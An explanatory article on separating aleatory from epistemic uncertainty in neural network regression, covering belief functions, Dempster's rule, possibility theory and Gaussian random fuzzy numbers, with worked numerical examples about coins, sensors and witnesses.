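# Separating aleatory from epistemic uncertainty in neural network predictions with belief functions and random fuzzy numbers

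## What are the two kinds of uncertainty, and why might one probability distribution not be enough?

Uncertainty quantification, a part of statistics and machine learning, measures how far a prediction may be wrong. Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is variability in the outcome that more knowledge cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or better evidence could reduce it. For example, a neural network that forecasts how long a patient will stay in hospital may be wrong because patients with identical records recover at different speeds, which is aleatory uncertainty. It may also be wrong because the training data contained hardly any similar patients, which is epistemic uncertainty.

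The distinction may not matter to a user who has to act on the forecast at once. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) that a decision-maker can often refuse or delay a decision, or collect data on the cases they know least about. More records will reduce the uncertainty about an unusual patient, but not the natural spread in recovery times.

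Most neural networks express uncertainty through probability alone. Thierry Denœux, a computer scientist at the Université de technologie de Compiègne in France, has led work that also uses belief functions and possibility theory. His networks for regression (predicting a number) output one figure for the spread of outcomes and another for how far a user can rely on that spread. Both formalisms are decades old, and the argument for them does not depend on neural networks.

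### Two coins

Uncertainty about the next toss of a coin known to be fair is aleatory, because even a million more tosses would leave the probability of heads at 1/2. The next toss of a possibly bent coin that nobody has ever tossed is also random, but here we don't know the coin's bias, the share of heads it would give in the long run. This ignorance is epistemic, and a few hundred tosses would remove most of it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also give a purely epistemic example, whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about this as about a coin toss, but could find the answer in a dictionary.

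"Aleatory" comes from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) trace the aleatory idea to Pascal and Fermat, who worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance. They find the epistemic idea in Pascal's wager on the existence of God, where the answer is fixed but unknown to the bettor. For the modern terms, *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1975 work, which distinguished probability as stable frequency from probability as degree of belief. Engineers adopted the terms in risk analysis, and machine-learning researchers, who usually write "aleatoric", did so between about 2014 and 2017.

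Whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic depends on the model. Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on engineering risk, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew a fair coin's full physical state in the air could predict the face better than chance, so even the coin's uncertainty can be classified either way, depending on the modeller's choice. Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, make the same point with a pendulum. Uncertainty about its starting angle is epistemic if the angle is fixed but badly measured, but if a person releases the pendulum by hand, slightly differently each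 time, a modeller may treat the angle as random, which makes the uncertainty aleatory.

Adding an input to a model can also change the amount of each kind of uncertainty. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly when a second feature is included. Aleatory uncertainty then falls, but epistemic uncertainty rises because a model with more inputs needs more data. Any estimate of either kind therefore depends on the choice of inputs and model, and researchers still disagree about whether a network's outputs can separate the two at all.

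### What a predicted variance leaves out

A common network for regression takes an input x and outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which together define a normal distribution for the outcome y. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), a score that is low when the predicted distribution puts high density on what actually happened. For one training case, leaving out a constant, it is

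NLL = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)).

The squared term penalises prediction errors, more heavily when the predicted variance is small. The logarithm penalises large variances, which keeps the network from lowering its loss by predicting a very large variance everywhere.

Suppose several training cases share the same input, and the network is flexible enough to fit that input independently of the others. The loss is then lowest when μ equals the average of the outcomes and σ² equals their average squared distance from it. Two outcomes, 9 and 11, give a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, but so do two thousand outcomes split evenly between 9 and 11, so μ and σ² don't show how many cases they are based on.

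The problem is worse when an input has only one observed outcome. The network can match that outcome exactly and shrink σ² towards zero, which lowers the loss without limit, so its most confident prediction is at an input with a single observation. Where there are no observations, the loss does not constrain the outputs, which depend on the weights fitted elsewhere. Real networks are smoother than this and their designers constrain them in various ways, but the outputs still don't show how many observations they were based on. The variance estimates aleatory uncertainty, and neither output measures how well the data determined the mean or the variance itself.

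Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that training a probabilistic predictor usually means selecting a single hypothesis, so the predictions don't represent epistemic uncertainty about that hypothesis. In their example, the image classifier EfficientNet mislabeled test photographs as "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall", with probabilities of 83% and 88% respectively.

### The argument against a single distribution

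Widening the distribution wherever data are scarce would not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because a distribution widened for lack of knowledge looks the same as one that is wide because outcomes vary. The coins are the simplest example. Heads gets probability 1/2 for the fair coin, and also for the untossed coin, since nothing favours either face. A coin that has come up heads in 50 of 100 tosses gets 1/2 too, because the evidence is plentiful but balanced. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whom Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite, insisted that not knowing the chances and knowing that they are equal are different states of knowledge. A single probability cannot represent that difference.

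One difficulty is that probabilities must add up to 1. Someone who lowers the probability of heads must raise the probability of tails by the same amount, even without evidence for tails. With a plain set of possible outcomes, adding an outcome makes the set less informative but doesn't make the others any less possible.

For continuous quantities, two uniform distributions meant to express the same ignorance can also give different probabilities to the same event. Suppose we know only that a cube's side measures between 1 and 2 metres. A uniform distribution on the side gives probability 0.5 to a side under 1.5 metres, which is the same event as a volume under 3.375 cubic metres. But we could instead put a uniform distribution on the volume, which lies between 1 and 8 cubic metres. The event then has probability (3.375 − 1)/7, or about 0.34.

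### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat probability as rational degree of belief, so they use the same calculus for chance and ignorance. *It's all in your head* (2026) states that a probability always describes a degree of belief, even when randomness causes the uncertainty. The paper relies on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that if a person thinks the order of the tosses in an endless series is irrelevant, that person's probabilities must be the same as if the coin had a fixed unknown bias with a probability distribution over it. For a single bet on the next toss, the fair coin and the untossed coin are worth the same.

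De Finetti's theorem also shows how a Bayesian can tell the coins apart. The Bayesian keeps a second-order distribution, which here is a distribution over the coin's bias. For the fair coin, it puts all its probability on 1/2. For the untossed coin, it might be uniform from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. For the coin that landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, the same uniform distribution has narrowed around 1/2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. One more head then raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3 for the untossed coin and to about 0.505 for the coin tossed 100 times, but leaves it at 1/2 for the fair coin.

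This reply defeats the argument in its simplest form, because a Bayesian model holds more than one distribution. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis on networks that predict belief functions, includes Bayesian approaches among those that struggle with epistemic uncertainty because one distribution cannot capture ignorance. A Bayesian model loses information at the last step, when it averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighting each by its probability given the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with the coin: averaging over a uniform distribution on the bias gives 1/2, and so does averaging over certainty that the bias is 1/2. A user who receives only the average cannot recover what produced it, but a designer can keep the rest of the information.

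A harder problem is choosing the prior, which is the starting point for the second-order distribution. A uniform prior over the coin's bias has the same problem as the cube example, because it is not uniform over other descriptions of the same coin. Statisticians have designed "non-informative" priors to reduce this problem, but whether any of them represents ignorance is still disputed.

The other problem is how to express the spread of a second-order distribution as a number. Entropy, the usual measure, ignores where the probability lies. A distribution spread evenly over coin biases between 0.25 and 0.75 has the same entropy as one spread evenly over biases below 0.25 and above 0.75, though the first coin is probably near fair and the second is certainly lopsided. Variance distinguishes the two, but it ranks the lopsided coin as more uncertain (0.146) than a uniform distribution over all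 biases (0.083), which many would consider the state of least knowledge.

According to *probly* (2026), the two main representations in current use are second-order distributions and credal sets. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions with no weights on its members. Belief functions instead put probability on sets of outcomes.

### Belief functions

The statistician Arthur Dempster laid the groundwork for belief functions in 1967, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a theory of evidence in a book of 1976. Write Θ for the set of possible answers to a question, here {heads, tails}. A mass function m gives every subset of Θ a weight of zero or more. The weights add up to 1, and the empty set gets none. In the words of a lecture by Denœux (2026), *Quantification of Prediction Uncertainty using Random Fuzzy Sets*, m(A) is the probability that the evidence "only says" that the answer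 lies in A. Every statement B then has a degree of belief and a degree of plausibility:

Bel(B) = the sum of m(A) over all non-empty sets A that lie inside B

Pl(B) = the sum of m(A) over all sets A that overlap B = 1 − Bel(not B)

Belief in B is the total mass of evidence that implies B, and plausibility is the total mass of evidence compatible with B, so belief never exceeds plausibility. If all the mass is assigned to single answers, the two are equal and form an ordinary probability distribution.

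Denœux (2025), in *Generalised Evidence Theory*, uses the example of a sensor that is reliable with probability 0.8. Suppose it reads a coin under a cup as heads. If the sensor works, the coin shows heads; otherwise, the reading carries no information and either face may be up. So m({heads}) = 0.8 and m({heads, tails}) = 0.2. Heads has belief 0.8 and plausibility 1, while tails has belief 0 and plausibility 0.2. The 0.2 is the probability that the reading is uninformative, and none of it counts as evidence for tails.

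To get a probability of heads from the same reading, a Bayesian needs two more numbers, the prior probability of heads and how often a faulty sensor shows heads. If both are 1/2, the probability of heads given the reading is 0.9, but if a faulty sensor always shows heads, it falls to 0.83. The Bayesian calculation is the right one when there are grounds for choosing those numbers, and the belief function is meant for cases where there are none.

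The vacuous mass function, with m(Θ) = 1, is the extreme case and represents complete ignorance. Every statement except Θ itself has belief 0, and every statement that is not impossible has plausibility 1. Changing the units or the description does not alter this ignorance. If all the mass for the cube's side is on the interval from 1 to 2, then all the mass for its volume is on the interval from 1 to 8, and the conversion does not assign probabilities to events within that interval.

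Two pieces of evidence combine through Dempster's rule. Take each pair of sets, one from each mass function, multiply their masses, and give the product to the intersection of the two sets. Some pairs may have nothing in common. The total product on such pairs is the degree of conflict, κ. The rule discards it and divides everything else by 1 − κ:

m(A) = [the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A] / (1 − κ), for non-empty A.

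Suppose a second sensor, also reliable with probability 0.8, is added and both sensors read heads. The coin's face remains unknown only if both are faulty, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. So m({heads}) = 0.96, and the two readings do not conflict.

Now suppose one sensor reads heads and the other reads tails. They cannot both be right, so they cannot both be working. That case had probability 0.64, so κ = 0.64. The remaining probabilities are 0.16 for heads (only the sensor that read heads works), 0.16 for tails, and 0.04 for the case where neither works. Dividing each by their sum, 0.36, gives 0.444, 0.444 and 0.111.

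| Evidence about the face | Mass on heads | Mass on tails | Mass on either | Bel(heads) | Pl(heads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair; no sensor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One sensor reads heads | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Both sensors read heads | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1 |
| The sensors disagree | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| Nothing at all | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

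A single probability distribution can't distinguish the last two rows, because symmetry would give heads a probability of 1/2 in both. In belief functions, the gap between belief and plausibility is 0.11 with two contradictory readings and 1 with no readings.

The same example shows a drawback of Dempster's rule. If the sensors are each reliable with probability 0.99 and they disagree, belief in heads is 0.497 and plausibility is 0.503, almost the same as in the row for the fair coin. Yet at least one sensor must have failed, and a sensible engineer would inspect them both. κ measures this conflict and is 0.98 here, but dividing by 1 − κ removes it from the combined masses. A system that relies on Dempster's rule should therefore report κ separately.

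The rule also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If both sensors share a power supply and fail together, 0.96 is too high and 0.8 is closer to the truth.

The gap between belief and plausibility also closes when a belief function is combined with a probability distribution. If one reading of heads from the 0.8 sensor is combined with a prior of 1/2 for each face, Dempster's rule gives heads a belief and a plausibility of 0.83. This is the same answer a Bayesian would get by assuming that a faulty sensor always shows heads, although nobody stated that assumption.

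Researchers also disagree about what the two numbers mean. Hüllermeier and Waegeman place belief functions among the formalisms that in essence work with sets of probability distributions, which makes belief and plausibility the lowest and highest probabilities in the set. In *Reasoning with fuzzy and uncertain evidence using epistemic random fuzzy sets*, Denœux (2022) rejects that interpretation for his own theory. In his theory, belief measures how far the evidence supports a proposition and plausibility measures how far it leaves the proposition open, and no true probability has to lie between them. The choice of interpretation affects testing, because data can directly contradict an interval meant to contain a real frequency but not a degree of support.

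### Possibility theory

Evidence can also be vague. A witness who reports that the temperature was "about 20 degrees" may be perfectly reliable and still leave no sharp set of temperatures to put mass on. Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets for such statements in 1965 and built possibility theory on them in 1978. In a fuzzy set, membership is a matter of degree from 0 to 1. Let the membership of a temperature in "about 20" be 1 at exactly 20 degrees and fall in a straight line to 0 at 15 and at 25. If the statement is all that anyone knows, that curve becomes a possibility distribution π: it gives how compatible each value is with the evidence, and at least one value must be fully possible. Any statement B then has two degrees:

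Possibility: Π(B) = the highest value of π inside B

Necessity: N(B) = 1 − Π(not B)

"Above 22 degrees" has possibility 0.6, the height of the curve at 22, and necessity 0. "Between 18 and 22" has possibility 1, because it includes 20. Its necessity is 0.4, which is 1 minus 0.6, the possibility of a temperature outside that range. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two possibilities, whereas the probabilities of mutually exclusive events are added. Possibilities therefore don't have to sum to a fixed total, and a curve equal to 1 everywhere expresses complete ignorance.

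Necessity is a belief function, and possibility is the corresponding plausibility function. Cutting the curve at each height from 0 to 1 gives nested intervals that narrow as the height increases, and spreading mass evenly over the heights reproduces both measures. But as Denœux explains in the 2022 paper, combining two necessity measures with Dempster's rule gives a belief function that is no longer a necessity measure, so the result falls outside possibility theory.

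One rule of possibility theory combines two curves by multiplying them point by point and rescaling the product so that its peak is 1. If another witness independently says "about 22 degrees", with a curve of the same shape, the product peaks at 21 degrees with height 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dividing by 0.64 makes 21 degrees fully possible and gives 20 degrees a possibility of 0.94. Multiplication lets independent reports reinforce each other, and their order makes no difference.

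Real evidence is often both vague and unreliable. Denœux's 2025 lecture gives the example of a witness who says that Monday's temperature was "high" and who can be trusted with probability 0.5. So with probability 0.5 the fuzzy set "high" constrains the temperature, and otherwise nothing does. A mass function on sharp sets cannot represent the vagueness of "high", and a single possibility distribution cannot represent the doubt about the witness. Denœux therefore represents both with a random fuzzy set, a probability distribution over possibility distributions.

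## What is a Gaussian random fuzzy number?

A Gaussian random fuzzy number (GRFN) represents incomplete knowledge of a quantity with three parameters: a mean μ, a variance σ² and a precision h. Denœux introduced GRFNs in 2022 because belief functions lacked a practical model for continuous quantities. Dempster's rule, which combines belief functions, is easy to apply to a short list of possible answers, such as heads and tails, but it often requires computer simulation for a quantity that can take any value. Short formulas combine two GRFNs into another GRFN.

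### From random sets to random fuzzy sets

A mass function is equivalent to a random set. The evidence has several possible interpretations, each with a probability, and each interpretation confines the answer to some set. The belief that the answer is in a set B is the probability that the random set lies inside B, and the plausibility is the probability that it overlaps B. These definitions also cover continuous quantities, where the random set is often an interval with random end points.

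A random fuzzy set assigns each interpretation a possibility distribution rather than a sharp set. In the earlier example, a witness who is reliable with probability 0.5 says that Monday's temperature was "high". Suppose "high" has possibility 0 up to 20 degrees, rises in a straight line to 1 at 30 degrees, and stays at 1 above that. This distribution applies if the witness is reliable. If the witness is unreliable, every temperature has possibility 1.

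Each interpretation gives B a necessity N(B) and a possibility Π(B). Belief and plausibility are the averages of these over the interpretations:

Bel(B) = expected value of N(B)

Pl(B) = expected value of Π(B)

Let B be "above 25 degrees". If the witness is reliable, B has possibility 1 and necessity 0.5, since a temperature of exactly 25 degrees still has possibility 0.5. If the witness is unreliable, B has possibility 1 and necessity 0. So Pl(B) = 1 and Bel(B) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. The belief would be 0.5 if a fully reliable witness had said "high", or if a half-reliable witness had said "above 25 degrees". It is lower here because the evidence is both vague and doubtful.

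The lecture *Random fuzzy sets for uncertainty propagation* (Denœux, 2026) shows how random fuzzy sets include three older models. A random fuzzy set is a random set if every curve takes only the values 0 and 1, an ordinary random variable if every curve allows just one point, and a possibility distribution if there is only one curve. The lecture also calls belief and plausibility "lower and upper probabilities", a traditional name, although Denœux's 2022 paper does not treat them as bounds on a true probability.

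### The three parameters

A GRFN uses bell-shaped possibility distributions. A Gaussian fuzzy number with centre m and precision h gives each value x the possibility

exp(−h(x − m)² / 2).

The curve equals 1 at m and falls to about 0.61 at a distance of 1/√h on either side, so a higher precision h makes it narrower. It has the same shape as a normal density but a different meaning, because its peak is always 1 and the area under it is irrelevant.

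In a GRFN, the centre is a random variable M with a normal distribution of mean μ and variance σ², while h stays fixed. Repeatedly drawing a centre from this distribution and placing the bell curve there gives many copies of the same curve in different positions. σ² determines how far the copies scatter, and h determines how narrow each one is.

| Parameter value | What the GRFN becomes |
|---|---|
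| h infinite | An ordinary normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²; belief equals plausibility |
| σ² = 0 | A single bell-shaped possibility distribution centred on μ |
| h = 0 | Vacuous: every curve is flat at 1, whatever μ and σ² are |

When h = 0, a computer will still print values for the mean μ and the variance σ², but they carry no information. Anyone who reads only these two values will mistake complete ignorance for an ordinary forecast.

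Whether σ² describes aleatory uncertainty and h epistemic uncertainty depends on how the GRFN is built, not on the definition alone. Denœux described them in 2022 as probabilistic and possibilistic uncertainty, and probability in a random fuzzy set can also express ignorance, as it does for the witness's reliability. In *Quantifying Prediction Uncertainty in Regression using Random Fuzzy Sets*, Denœux matched σ² with aleatory and h with epistemic uncertainty for the outputs of a neural network. The match holds well when n independent measurements with a known variance of 1 are used to predict the next one, because σ² is then 1 regardless of n, and h is n.

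Precision also depends on the unit of measurement. Multiplying a quantity by λ multiplies σ² by λ² and divides h by λ². A precision of 10 for a temperature in degrees Celsius becomes about 3.1 in degrees Fahrenheit, so no universal threshold defines a "high" h. The product hσ² has no unit and appears in most of the formulas below.

### The plausibility of a single value

The contour function pl(x) gives the plausibility of each single value x. It is the average height of the random bell curve at x:

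pl(x) = [1 / √(1 + hσ²)] × exp(−h(x − μ)² / (2(1 + hσ²))).

For h above zero, the exponent equals −(x − μ)² / (2(σ² + 1/h)), so the contour is another bell curve whose width depends on σ² + 1/h. A wide contour may reflect scattered centres or imprecise curves, but its height distinguishes them. For example, σ² + 1/h is 1.1 both when σ² = 1 and h = 10 and when σ² = 0.1 and h = 1, but the peak is 0.30 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

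At h = 0, the contour is 1 everywhere. As h grows, the GRFN approaches an ordinary normal distribution, in which any exact value has probability zero, so the contour falls toward zero everywhere. A low peak is therefore not a sign of weak evidence, and judging how much a GRFN supports a prediction requires looking at intervals.

### The belief and plausibility of an interval

If the random centre M falls inside an interval from a to b, the interval contains the peak of the curve and has possibility 1. If M falls outside, the interval's possibility is the height of the curve at the end point nearer to M. The interval's necessity is 0 if M falls outside it. If M falls inside, the necessity is 1 minus the height of the curve at the nearer end point, because the curve is no higher than this anywhere outside the interval. Averaging the possibility over M gives the interval's plausibility, and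 averaging the necessity gives its belief.

Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and let

P = Φ((b − μ)/σ) − Φ((a − μ)/σ), the probability that M falls inside the interval,

s = σ√(1 + hσ²), c = (a + b)/2 − μ, and d = hσ²(b − a)/2.

Then

Pl([a, b]) = P + pl(a) Φ((a − μ)/s) + pl(b) [1 − Φ((b − μ)/s)]

Bel([a, b]) = P − pl(a) [Φ((c + d)/s) − Φ((a − μ)/s)] − pl(b) [Φ((b − μ)/s) − Φ((c − d)/s)].

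P is always at least the belief and at most the plausibility. The formula for belief subtracts two terms, one for each half of the interval, because the nearer end point changes at the middle.

Denœux's 2022 preprint omits d from the formula for belief. The mistake is easy to miss because the shorter formula still gives the right answers when h is zero or infinite. Computing the average gives the version above, which Denœux also used in his 2025 lecture.

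The following table applies the formulas to the interval from −2 to 2 for a GRFN with μ = 0 and σ² = 1. Its last column is half the distance between the lower and upper expectations, which the next subsection explains.

| Precision h | Bel | Pl | √(π/2h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | not defined |
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.999 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 0.516 | 0.995 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.883 | 0.981 | 0.40 |
| infinite | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0 |

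Without d, the belief would be 0.204 instead of 0.084 for h = 0.1, and 0.932 instead of 0.883 for h = 10.

All five rows have the same mean and variance, so a network that output only those two numbers would give the interval a probability of 0.954 each time. Increasing the precision raises the belief from 0 to 0.954 but hardly affects the plausibility, because the interval contains the most plausible value in every row. For h = 0.1, the end points have a possibility of 0.82 even when the centre is in the middle of the interval, so the necessity is only 0.18. A high belief at this precision requires a much wider interval.

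### Lower and upper expectations

An ordinary random variable has one expected value, but a GRFN has a lower and an upper one. Cutting the bell curve at a height α between 0 and 1 gives an interval that extends √(−2 ln α / h) on either side of M. The lower expectation is the average of the left end points over all centres and all heights, and the upper expectation is the average of the right end points. They are

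μ − √(π/(2h)) and μ + √(π/(2h)).

The variance σ² does not appear, because centres to the left and right of μ cancel out. The gap between the two expectations therefore depends only on h, and it is easier to interpret than h because it has the same unit as the quantity itself. For a hospital stay in days, h = 0.1 means that the expected stay is uncertain by about four days in each direction. This is not a range for an individual patient's stay, because it leaves out the scatter σ².

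### The product-intersection rule

Suppose two independent pieces of evidence concern the same quantity. The product-intersection rule combines their random fuzzy sets in three steps:

1. Pair each interpretation of one piece of evidence with each interpretation of the other, and multiply their probabilities.
2. For each pair, multiply the two possibility distributions point by point and rescale the product so that its peak is 1.
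3. Adjust the probabilities of the pairs for conflict.

The height of the product before rescaling measures how compatible the two interpretations are. It is 1 if some value is fully possible under both, and 0 if no value is possible under both. *Hard normalization* removes only the pairs with height 0, while *soft normalization* multiplies the probability of every pair by its height. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With soft normalization, the degree of conflict κ is 1 minus the average height. With sharp sets, every height is 0 or 1, so both versions reduce to Dempster's rule.

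Suppose a second witness, also reliable with probability 0.5, reports that Monday's temperature was "about 20 degrees", with the same triangular curve from 15 to 25 degrees as before. If both witnesses are reliable, we multiply the two curves. The product peaks at 22.5 degrees, where "high" has possibility 0.25 and "about 20" has possibility 0.5, so its height is 0.125.

| Reliable witnesses | Initial probability | Height | After hard normalization | After soft normalization |
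|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Only the first | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Only the second | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The reports are barely compatible, which is a reason to doubt that both witnesses are reliable. Soft normalization lowers the probability that both are reliable from 0.25 to 0.04, with κ = 0.22. Hard normalization leaves it at 0.25 because the curves overlap slightly.

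The order in which evidence is combined makes no difference under either version. The curves are multiplied because, according to Denœux, the product is the only operation of its kind that allows rescaled intersections to be grouped in any order. Vacuous evidence has no effect on the result.

### Combining two GRFNs

The product of two Gaussian curves with centres M₁ and M₂ and precisions h₁ and h₂ is another Gaussian curve, with centre (h₁M₁ + h₂M₂)/(h₁ + h₂) and precision h₁ + h₂. Its height before rescaling is exp(−k(M₁ − M₂)²/2), where k = h₁h₂/(h₁ + h₂).

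A Gaussian curve never reaches zero when its precision is finite, so the height is always positive. Hard normalization therefore removes nothing. The combined centre is simply a weighted average of two independent normal variables, and the combined GRFN has

μ₁₂ = (h₁μ₁ + h₂μ₂) / (h₁ + h₂)

σ₁₂² = (h₁²σ₁² + h₂²σ₂²) / (h₁ + h₂)²

h₁₂ = h₁ + h₂.

Soft normalization gives more weight to pairs of centres that lie close together. This pulls the two means towards each other and makes the centres correlated. With v = 1 + k(σ₁² + σ₂²), the adjusted means, variances and covariance are

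m₁ = μ₁ + kσ₁²(μ₂ − μ₁)/v and m₂ = μ₂ + kσ₂²(μ₁ − μ₂)/v

s₁² = σ₁²(1 + kσ₂²)/v and s₂² = σ₂²(1 + kσ₁²)/v

s₁₂ = kσ₁²σ₂²/v.

The combined GRFN then has

μ₁₂ = (h₁m₁ + h₂m₂) / (h₁ + h₂)

σ₁₂² = (h₁²s₁² + h₂²s₂² + 2h₁h₂s₁₂) / (h₁ + h₂)²

h₁₂ = h₁ + h₂,

and the degree of conflict is

κ = 1 − (1/√v) exp(−k(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2v)).

Both versions are available in the R package evreg. Its manual, *Evidential Regression* (Denoeux, 2024), combines two GRFNs, one with mean 1, variance 1 and precision 2, and the other with mean 2, variance 4 and precision 3. Both sets of formulas give a precision of 5. The hard formulas give a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 1.6, while the soft formulas give a mean of 1.26 and a variance of 0.91, with κ = 0.65.

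The means differ because the hard rule weights each source by its precision alone. The source with mean 2 is slightly more precise, so it gets the larger weight, although its variance is four times as large. The soft rule's weights also depend on the variances. When both precisions are infinite, the soft rule gives the same result as multiplying two normal densities, with each mean weighted by the inverse of its variance. The hard formulas don't approach this result as the precisions grow. If h₁ and h₂ are equal and grow together, the combined mean stays halfway between the two means whatever the variances are.

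Denœux nevertheless chose hard normalization for his regression network, ENNreg, because the calculations are much simpler. ENNreg applies it to GRFNs from prototypes, which are learned points in the input space. The evreg function for combining two GRFNs uses soft normalization unless the user asks for the hard version.

Both rules add the precisions, so counting the same evidence twice doubles h. The independence assumption therefore directly affects how much a user appears to know. For the same reason, combining any GRFN with a Bayesian prior, however weak, makes the precision infinite, so belief and plausibility become equal, as they do under Dempster's rule.

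### Conflict that disappears

Suppose one source gives a mean of 0 and another gives a mean of 100, each with a variance of 1 and a precision of 10. By the hard rule, the combination has

μ₁₂ = (10 × 0 + 10 × 100)/20 = 50

σ₁₂² = (100 × 1 + 100 × 1)/400 = 0.5

h₁₂ = 20.

If both sources had given a mean of 50, the result would have been the same. The formulas for the variance and the precision do not contain the means, so a disagreement between the means, however large, changes neither the variance nor the precision. In this example, the combined GRFN gives a belief of 0.98 that the quantity lies between 48 and 52, a range that was practically impossible according to each source alone.

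The result arises because the rule rescales the product of two curves to a height of 1, however small that product is. Curves centred on 0 and 100 overlap, but their product has a height of e⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰, a decimal with more than 10,000 zeros after the point, and the rule still treats it like any other.

Soft normalization does not help here, because it also gives a mean of 50, a variance of 0.5 and a precision of 20. When the two sources have equal variances and equal precisions, the combined centre is the plain average of M₁ and M₂. This average is statistically independent of the difference between M₁ and M₂, and soft normalization uses only that difference. With unequal variances or precisions, disagreement can shift the combined mean, but the combined variance and precision still don't depend on the distance between the sources.

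Bayesian statistics has the same problem in this simple setting. Multiplying two normal densities with means of 0 and 100 and variances of 1 gives a normal density with mean 50 and variance 0.5. A Bayesian can avoid this problem with a model in which a source may be wrong or its variance is unknown. GRFNs need a similar addition because their third parameter, h, does not record conflict. Plentiful evidence can produce a high h whether or not the evidence agrees.

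Soft normalization produces κ, the degree of conflict, which a system can report with the combined GRFN. For the means of 0 and 100, κ equals 1 to more than 900 decimal places. But κ is hard to interpret on its own because it is already 0.70 when the two means are equal, since the centres scatter and two narrow curves seldom coincide. When the means are 2 apart, it is 0.88. A useful warning would therefore compare κ with its value for equal means. Hard normalization produces no κ to compare, and the evreg function returns a conflict of 0 for every pair of GRFNs.

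Researchers are still working on better measures. *Belief Functions and Machine Learning*, the list of conference papers from Denœux's laboratory (UMR CNRS 7253), includes an October 2026 paper by Denœux, Anne-Laure Jousselme and Frédéric Pichon on entropies as measures of conflict. It also includes Denœux's 2024 paper on combining dependent GRFNs.

### Fuzzy and crisp evidence

Two pieces of evidence can combine differently with new evidence even if each statement has the same belief and plausibility under both. We can return to the two witnesses who report temperatures of "about 20 degrees" and "about 22 degrees".

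One reading is that the witnesses are reliable but vague, so the evidence is fuzzy and each curve is a fixed possibility distribution. As before, the product of the curves peaks at 21 degrees with a height of 0.64, and rescaling raises that height to 1.

Alternatively, each witness may have had in mind a sharp interval of unknown width, centred on the stated temperature. If every half-width from 0 to 5 degrees is equally likely, this random interval gives the same belief and plausibility as the fuzzy curve. The evidence is now crisp but uncertain, so Dempster's rule applies. The two intervals do not overlap if their half-widths add up to less than 2 degrees, which has probability 0.08. The plausibility of 21 degrees is therefore 0.64/0.92, or about 0.70, instead of 1.

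The answers differ because multiplying the curves and discarding incompatible intervals are different operations. In both cases, though, the combined contour is proportional to the product of the original contours. Denœux concludes that to combine two belief functions, one must examine the evidence behind them and decide whether it is fuzzy or crisp and whether it is independent.

This is a drawback of the theory, because an analyst who receives only a table of beliefs and plausibilities does not have enough information to update them. For data from independent samples, however, there is a good reason to choose the fuzzy reading. Likelihoods from such samples multiply, and taking the product of the rescaled curves is consistent with this, while Dempster's rule is not.

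### Vectors and sums

A Gaussian random fuzzy vector describes several quantities. The mean becomes a vector, and the variance and precision become matrices Σ and H. The off-diagonal entries of Σ describe how the random centres vary together. The off-diagonal entries of H describe links between the quantities within each possibility distribution, so learning one quantity narrows down another. The vector can be split into separate GRFNs without losing information only if both matrices are diagonal.

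Whether averaging quantities reduces ignorance about them depends on how we combine their possibility distributions. The average of 100 quantities, each with its own independent GRFN with variance 1 and precision 1, has variance 1/100, as in ordinary statistics. Under the formula for sums in Denœux's 2022 paper, which uses the lowest of the individual possibilities, the average still has precision 1. Under the formula for vectors in his 2026 lecture, which multiplies the individual possibilities, it has precision 100.

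If the possibility of a combination of values is the lowest of the individual possibilities, all 100 quantities can lie off-centre in the same direction as easily as one of them can. If it is the product, each additional departure makes the combination less possible. Taking the lowest is more cautious, and probably more sensible, when one faulty calibration could have affected all the quantities. When the gaps in knowledge are unrelated, the product is closer to how independent errors behave. So a GRFN for each quantity is not enough to determine the precision of their average.

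### Transformed GRFNs and mixtures

A GRFN covers the whole number line, is symmetric and has a single peak. It therefore poorly describes the length of a hospital stay, which can't be negative and is often short but occasionally very long. Denœux handles such quantities by transforming the scale. A lognormal random fuzzy number is a GRFN for the logarithm of a positive quantity, and a logit-normal one is a GRFN for the logit of a proportion between 0 and 1.

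The interval formulas also apply to transformed variables. If the logarithm of a stay in days has a GRFN with μ = 0, σ² = 1 and h = 10, then the belief that the stay lasts between e⁻² and e² days (0.14 to 7.4) is 0.883, the same as for the interval from −2 to 2 in the table. Combining two pieces of evidence before or after the transformation gives the same result if both use the same transformation.

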